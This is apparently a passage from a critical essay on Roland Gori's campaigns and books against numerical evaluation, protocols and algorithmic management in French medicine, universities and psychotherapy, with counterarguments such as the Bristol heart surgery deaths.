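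These attendance figures and the signature counts all come from Gori himself. He told Pratiques in April 2012 that there were almost 90,000 signatures, and a year later told Branchereau there were just over 90,000. If both figures are right, hardly anyone was still signing by then, and most of the support dated from the movement's first three years. The movement had become a national association with a council and a charter of shared values but no local sections, and it mainly organised days of debate, such as one on journalism in May 2013. It demanded that the state replace its evaluation agencies with councils of professionals and citizens. France did replace its agency for evaluating universities and research soon afterwards, but with another national evaluation body rather than the councils the movement wanted. The movement did succeed in giving scattered professions a common complaint.

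### What is wrong with being evaluated?

Gori made this complaint most fully in *La Folie évaluation* (2011), published with Alain Abelhauser and Marie-Jean Sauret. When he described the work to Branchereau, he also credited Del Volgo and Jean-Claude Maleval. In the book, "evaluation" means judging professional work by numbers and conformity to procedure instead of by its purpose. Gori regards this as a new sort of censorship. Academics may write what they like, but their work doesn't count if it appears in a journal without the required format and ranking. He calls the system voluntary servitude because people want accreditation and so do most of the policing themselves.

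Gori's favourite example is hospital funding. Under the *tarification à l'activité* (T2A), which France introduced from 2004, a hospital receives a set tariff for each stay according to the type of treatment. Doctors in public hospitals remain on salaries, so the pressure reaches them through their department's budget. Gori imagined a manager telling a children's surgical team that it was 50 operations short of the 100 needed to balance the unit's books, and asked whether the team should go and run over children outside schools to make up the difference.

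A surgeon deciding on a borderline case should ask whether the operation will help the child, but now also has a reason to operate that has nothing to do with the child. An hour spent explaining why surgery can wait may bring in no money. Gori says such outside criteria pervert the professional act. He makes the same argument about school tests, where better scores may show only that pupils have practised the test. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had argued in the 1970s that a measure becomes corrupted once decisions depend on it, and neither man's argument depends on psychoanalysis.

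But the old system had incentives too. French public hospitals used to have fixed budgets based largely on those of previous years, so treating more patients did not automatically bring in more money. The manager in Gori's story may also be right to question a unit that operates half as often as expected, since it may be in the wrong place or too small for its surgeons to keep up their skills. Gori names no hospital and gives no figures on unnecessary operations, so his example shows a temptation to operate unnecessarily but doesn't establish that harm resulted.

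Another of his comparisons weakens his argument. He speaks of a "Findus policy", after the frozen-food company caught up in the 2013 horsemeat scandal, because inspectors had checked labels and paperwork while nobody looked at what was in the packet. The comparison neatly illustrates form winning over substance, but laboratory tests on the meat exposed the fraud, which is a reason for better measurement.

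The dispute is sharpest over psychotherapy. In 2004 INSERM reviewed psychoanalytic therapies, cognitive-behavioural therapies, and family and couple therapies. INSERM found evidence that cognitive-behavioural therapy worked for most of the disorders it considered, and much less evidence for psychoanalytic therapy, chiefly in personality disorders. Analysts protested that controlled trials favour short treatments aimed at one symptom, and in 2005 the health minister had the report removed from the ministry's website. Defenders of evidence-based care thought the analysts were using political influence to escape a test that others had to pass. In their view, if each school may choose its own criteria, patients cannot tell a good treatment from a useless one.

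Gori told Branchereau that accounting for one's work is a democratic duty, and that comparison is necessary in a society where birth no longer determines rank. He wants each kind of work, such as healing, teaching or judging, to be evaluated by its own criteria, which peers, ordinary citizens, users and funders would apply together. Stitou likewise reads him as opposing the ideological misuse of evaluation, not evaluation itself.

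This reply works much better against T2A than against the INSERM review, because patients' recovery is not foreign to psychotherapy in the way that income per department is foreign to medicine. A council that included patients would surely ask about recovery, and would soon want to compare treatments. Analysts can fairly say that trials measured too few kinds of improvement over too short a time, or that a lack of trials doesn't prove a lack of effect. Both are reasons to do better studies. Instead, Gori tends to explain the success of cognitive-behavioural therapy by its affinity with an economy in which people are expected to solve problems and perform, which leaves open whether the therapy helps them. He and Del Volgo also use common measures when these favour their side, as in 2011, when they cited a pooled analysis of drug trials to cast doubt on antidepressants.

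### Citizen or analyst?

These campaigns and books seem to conflict with Gori's rule against psychoanalysing society. He answers that he writes as a citizen with long experience of universities and clinical practice, and "surtout pas" ("certainly not") as an expert. He dislikes journalists asking what "the psychoanalyst" thinks, since a psychoanalyst works in an armchair and has no special view of a minister's tax scandal.

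Most of his case passes this test. His history of medical authority comes from Foucault, his analysis of norms from Canguilhem, and his criticism of T2A from reasoning about incentives. A reader can check all of it without believing in the unconscious. His title presumably helps him get invited, but he is entitled to mention his profession when he speaks as a citizen.

He is less strict when he explains why people give in. To explain why professionals keep up appearances, he draws on analysts such as Helene Deutsch and Donald Winnicott, who described patients adapting like chameleons to an intrusive environment. This applies a finding from treatment to whole professions, which is what he told his colleagues not to do. In 2012 he told Pratiques that neoliberalism had struck France like a trauma, that "we" were not yet cured, and that the country had a diagnosis for this disease of civilisation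 but no treatment. He probably meant this as a figure of speech, but he was still describing a political disagreement as an illness, despite being a critic of medicalisation.

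## What does he argue about norms, automatism and algorithms?

From 2011 on, Gori wrote about ten essays for the publisher Les Liens qui libèrent, aimed more at general readers than at colleagues. He kept returning to the question, raised by the campaigns, of why professionals who complained about procedures went on applying them.

### Thought that has moved into the procedure

Gori first took this up at length in *La Dignité de penser* (2011). *Comment retrouver la dignité de penser dans une société d’automatismes ?* (Gori, 2012) summarised the book for a Quebec psychotherapy journal, starting from two meanings of the French verb *engager*. People engage themselves when they give their word and must then answer for it, while a cogwheel engaged with a rack can only follow the track. Gori thinks social life increasingly engages people in the second way. For example, a doctor who makes a decision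 has to answer for it, whereas a doctor who has followed the protocol can say that the protocol required it.

Gori takes his account of automatism from the philosopher Simone Weil, who was writing about factories in 1934. Weil observed that workers moved methodically without thinking methodically. An engineer had already done the thinking and built it into the machine, so the machine seemed to think while the people serving it behaved like automata. Gori adds that protocols, standards and databases can now serve as the machine, and that they prescribe the work of professionals too. Decisions pass from the professional to a computerised evaluation programme. People then stop asking whether a statement is true or just, and ask only whether it works ("ça marche").

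But routine doesn't always crush thought. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances as people learn to do more important things without thinking about them. A surgical team that runs through a checklist has more attention left for whatever is unusual about the patient. Gori doesn't really deny this, and his position is much more moderate than the phrase "society of automatisms" suggests. He writes that there is no going back on technology and that doing so might not even be desirable. At a minimum, he demands that people debate whether they need to translate something into "machine language" before they do it, and that they state the effects and limits of the translation. An appointments committee may count publications, for instance, as long as it also discusses the whole file.

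The phrase "machine language" comes from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who predicted in 1979 that knowledge would lose its place if it could not be put into machine terms. Gori told Le Snesup (2017) that this had happened in universities, where the humanities suffer because their results are hard to translate into those terms. He applies the prediction to psychoanalysis too. Freud was surprised that his case histories read like novels, and Gori thinks this closeness to storytelling does more to discredit psychoanalysis today than any failure of its method.

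If Gori is right, narrative disciplines should all lose ground, regardless of their results. He says the arts and humanities are the great losers but gives no figures.

Language models have since changed what counts as machine terms. Joubert (2026) explains in a psychoanalytic paper that these programs split ordinary language into tokens (words, syllables or characters) and build sentences by predicting the most likely next token, one at a time. A computer can therefore process a case history or a poem without anyone first turning it into a score. This undercuts Lyotard's forecast, although a university can still rank its staff by counting their articles.

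### How norms produce impostors

In *La Fabrique des imposteurs* ("the making of impostors", 2013), Gori argues that a society ruled by norms rewards people for appearances. A note to one of his later talks gives the book's date as 2014.

The process begins with the weakening of religious authority, which Gori had already used to explain the political role of medicine. Following the film-maker Pier Paolo Pasolini, he told Branchereau that a market society can govern without appealing to order, family, nation or church. Institutions still have to justify their decisions, so they issue more norms: regulations, circulars, standards and "soft law" (rules that guide conduct without being legally binding). Nobody has to defend these norms as just, because inspectors only have to check whether people conform to them. But inspectors see mainly the form of the work, so they will pass work that has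 the right form but no substance, and may fail good work because its form is wrong. People notice this and put their effort into the form.

Gori told *Le Snesup* that evaluators substitute reliability (agreement between judges) for validity (whether they are judging the right thing). Two assessors can agree on how many articles a physicist has published without knowing whether any of them is good. He also cited a Nobel laureate in physics, evidently Peter Higgs, who told the *Guardian* in December 2013 that he would not be productive enough for a university to hire him today.

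Higgs's remark supports only half of the thesis, since it suggests that the system may reject good people but not that it promotes fakes. For the other half, Gori points to plagiarism and fraud. Le Cornec Ubertini, reviewing his next book in *Notes de lecture*, reports that he sees their growth as a sign that people feel less obliged to recognise one another. But software has made plagiarism much easier to catch, so more known cases needn't mean more cheating. Impostors also did well when authority was strong. In Molière's *Tartuffe*, subtitled "the impostor", the title character gets into a rich household by imitating piety. Impostors probably copy whatever their society rewards, which fits Gori's picture of them as chameleons but makes the decline of authority less likely to be the cause.

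Gori relies on Deutsch and Winnicott to explain the impostor's psychology. Deutsch described "as if" patients, who seemed normal and capable but took their opinions and morals from the people around them, and changed both when they changed company. Winnicott, an English paediatrician and analyst, wrote about the "false self". If a carer keeps imposing her own gestures on a baby instead of responding to his, the baby learns to comply, and the compliance hides and protects what is his own. Gori likens the workplace to this intrusive carer, and sees the impostor as an over-adapted person who is as much a victim as a cheat.

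However, adults can also conform knowingly. A lecturer may fill in a form without taking it seriously and go back to teaching, with no disturbance of the self. Winnicott counted ordinary politeness as a healthy version of the false self, so Gori needs a way to tell when adaptation becomes harmful. He came closer to one in his 2022 interview with Pratiques, where he borrowed the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of a divided habitus, or set of ingrained habits. Professionals suffer, he said, because the habits of their trade conflict with those imposed by management. This explains, without a theory of infancy, why many of them are unhappy instead of becoming contented impostors.

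### Servitude and creolisation

Gori then broadened the subject from work to politics. In *Faut-il renoncer à la liberté pour être heureux ?* (2013 or 2014, depending on the source), he argues that governments have turned the promise of happiness into a promise of security, and that citizens give up their political freedom in exchange. In *L'Individu ingouvernable* (2015), he calls the autonomous individual a liberal fiction, because people become free only among others who recognise them. In *Un monde sans esprit* (2017), he argues that jihadist and nationalist movements fill the void left when managerial politics offers no shared ideal.

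*La Fabrique de nos servitudes* (2022) is about submission and ways out of it. In it, Gori goes back to Étienne de La Boétie, the sixteenth-century author of a discourse on voluntary servitude. He told *Pratiques* that people submit for two reasons. One is a willingness to become passive, which he links to Freud's death drive. The other is a need for events to make sense. People who have no better story, he said, will accept a painful and false one because it is at least coherent.

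The second reason is more persuasive, since it predicts that people will resist more readily once they have another story to tell. But both leave out what people can lose by refusing. A nurse may fill in a form she thinks is useless because she has rent to pay, and it is then harsh to call her compliance "voluntary". Le Cornec Ubertini reports that Gori ended the earlier book on happiness by recommending "I would prefer not to", the reply of Herman Melville's clerk Bartleby, who loses his job and dies in prison.

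By 2022 Gori was recommending something more inventive than refusal, which he calls a "utopian habitus". This is the ability to bring something new out of any situation that the protocol didn't foresee. He had been moving towards this idea for some time. His earlier essay on collapse, according to the description reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, presents utopia as something to seize at any moment rather than a better future that people keep postponing.

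His model for this is creolisation, an idea from the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant. When different peoples are thrown together, as in the Caribbean, they create languages and customs that none of them had before and nobody could have predicted. Gori had already called for a "creolisation" of knowledge in Le Snesup in 2017. In the 2022 book, he sets mixing and impurity against standardised models of production. The idea also extends his older interest in catachresis, because creole speakers turned their masters' words to new uses.

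Gori also draws on *marronnage*, the escape of enslaved people from the plantations. The novelist Patrick Chamoiseau extends the word to those who stayed but rebuilt a community at night through dance, song and storytelling. In a passage quoted in À contretemps' *Roland Gori et la passion créole*, Gori says that "we" do the same each time we tear ourselves away from "morbid rationalism".

Gori told Pratiques that the slave plantation was the almost perfect model of turning humans into instruments, and that professionals now have to serve a power which does this. The comparison is badly out of proportion, because a planter could sell a worker's children, while a hospital consultant who hates the indicators can resign. Creolisation is also hard to adopt as a method, because Glissant's point was that nobody can plan the result. Gori accepts this and refuses to draw up a utopian programme. His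 most useful proposal is that professionals should demand time and places at work to talk about what they are doing. A hospital ward could soon try this and find out whether it helps.

### Computers, data and algorithms

Gori commented on digital technology over a decade, mostly in relation to management or surveillance. In April 2012 he told Pratiques that the social system was confiscating thought in favour of digital data processing. In his article that autumn, he wrote that a computer calculates prodigiously but doesn't know the meaning of what it does. In the book on freedom and happiness, he complained of software that sorts mental illness into codes and so replaces conversation with the patient. In March 2017 he told Le Snesup that the "necessity" of algorithms and procedures had replaced free academic debate. He also wanted people to use the "formidable power" of new technologies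 and worldwide networks.

His fullest statement is a talk, apparently given in 2017 and published as Gori (2019) in *Un monde sans esprit. Comment sortir des violences nihilistes ?*. His main example is a London scheme for people who had committed minor offences while drunk. They wore an ankle bracelet that estimated their alcohol level from sweat every thirty minutes and sent an alert if they drank. Gori called it a portable superego (Freud's term for the conscience) screwed to the ankle. By his figures, fewer than 5% reoffended while wearing it, but the rate returned to the general average once it came off. He concluded that the machine had corrected behaviour without anyone asking why the person drank.

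Gori gave no source for the figures, and they support the scheme as well as his criticism of it. A bracelet that works only while it is worn still prevents fights during those months. Boris Johnson, whom Gori quotes, defended it as cheaper and more effective than prison. The figures are, however, a good reason to offer treatment along with the bracelet.

Gori's second example was the insurer Generali, which in July 2016 offered customers premiums that depended partly on how they lived, including their diet and exercise. He also expected employees to one day have chips under their skin that would tell them the day's tasks. He described software as an invisible form of Taylorism, the system in which managers study a job, break it into movements and prescribe each one. He said it is invisible because it looks like a game. He mentioned platforms mainly through the verb "uberise", which he used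 to mean breaking a trade into modules. In the discussion afterwards, he said the main fear was a "technocratic revolution" and that the general use of algorithms was a sign of it.

But he also said in that talk that digitisation can free people as well as enslave them, and that the danger lies in its social and political use. In October 2022, when a young woman at a screening of a film about him said that digital technology isolates us, he answered that we let it isolate us when the powerful misuse it. He told Pratiques that new technologies control people in real time and more tightly than before, but that nobody should destroy these technologies.

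This keeps Gori from blaming machines for what managers do, but it makes design sound more neutral than it is. A program that records every minute of a nurse's shift encourages close supervision, even if the hospital bought it to organise the rota.

Gori was talking about scoring, tracking and prescribed procedures in these remarks, not generative AI. He made them all before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. He has since continued to write about algorithms, including in the 2024 article on biopolitics.

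### The case for written rules

The later essays have found sympathetic readers in the professional and activist press. *Le Snesup* introduced Gori's analysis of universities as lucid, and Le Cornec Ubertini mostly explained the book she was reviewing. In *À contretemps*, a journal of the libertarian left, Sébastien Navarro wrote in December 2023 that he had never read Gori before and was delighted. *La Fabrique de nos servitudes* reminded him of villagers in Roussillon with whom he had just reopened an irrigation canal. His two reservations were both that Gori isn't radical enough. He found it rather naive to think that people could "poison" digital technology by filling it with words of love, and he called Gori's suggestion of lobbying the powerful very debatable.

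A patient might object that written rules and indicators can protect people from experts. By the early 1990s, babies in Bristol, England, were dying after heart surgery at an unusually high rate. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, collected figures while senior colleagues resisted his concerns. In 2001, a public inquiry estimated that between 30 and 35 more children under one had died there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. Parents could not have discovered this by talking to the surgeons, so they needed someone to count the deaths.

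Rules also bind experts in advance. A job candidate with no patron can point to the published criteria, and a patient can ask why a doctor departed from a guideline. Gori has reason to appreciate this, since he complained of regional lobbying over university posts in the 1980s, well before the indicators he attacks.

Gori has part of an answer. He admitted to Le Snesup that things were not idyllic before the new forms of evaluation and that not everything in them deserves rejection. In his 2012 article, he called official recognition of psychiatric disability essential for protecting vulnerable people and their rights, even though he disliked the competitive idea behind the word "handicap". In the 2017 talk, he quoted the preacher Henri-Dominique Lacordaire, who said that between the strong and the weak it is law that frees and liberty that enslaves. So he accepts rules in principle, but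 objects when experts issue norms that nobody has debated, or when people use a number to end a discussion. On those terms, he could welcome Bolsin's figures, because they led to a debate that colleagues had prevented.

One problem with debate is who takes part in it. Le Cornec Ubertini reports Gori's principle that debate should rank arguments and never people, but a surgeon has a title, a technical vocabulary and colleagues who will vouch for him, while a parent may have only the figures. In 2022 Gori told Pratiques that professionals must define the criteria for evaluation, which at Bristol would have left the decision with the people under suspicion. His earlier proposal to Branchereau, which also gave citizens, users and funders a say, would protect the parents better, as long as somebody still collected the figures.
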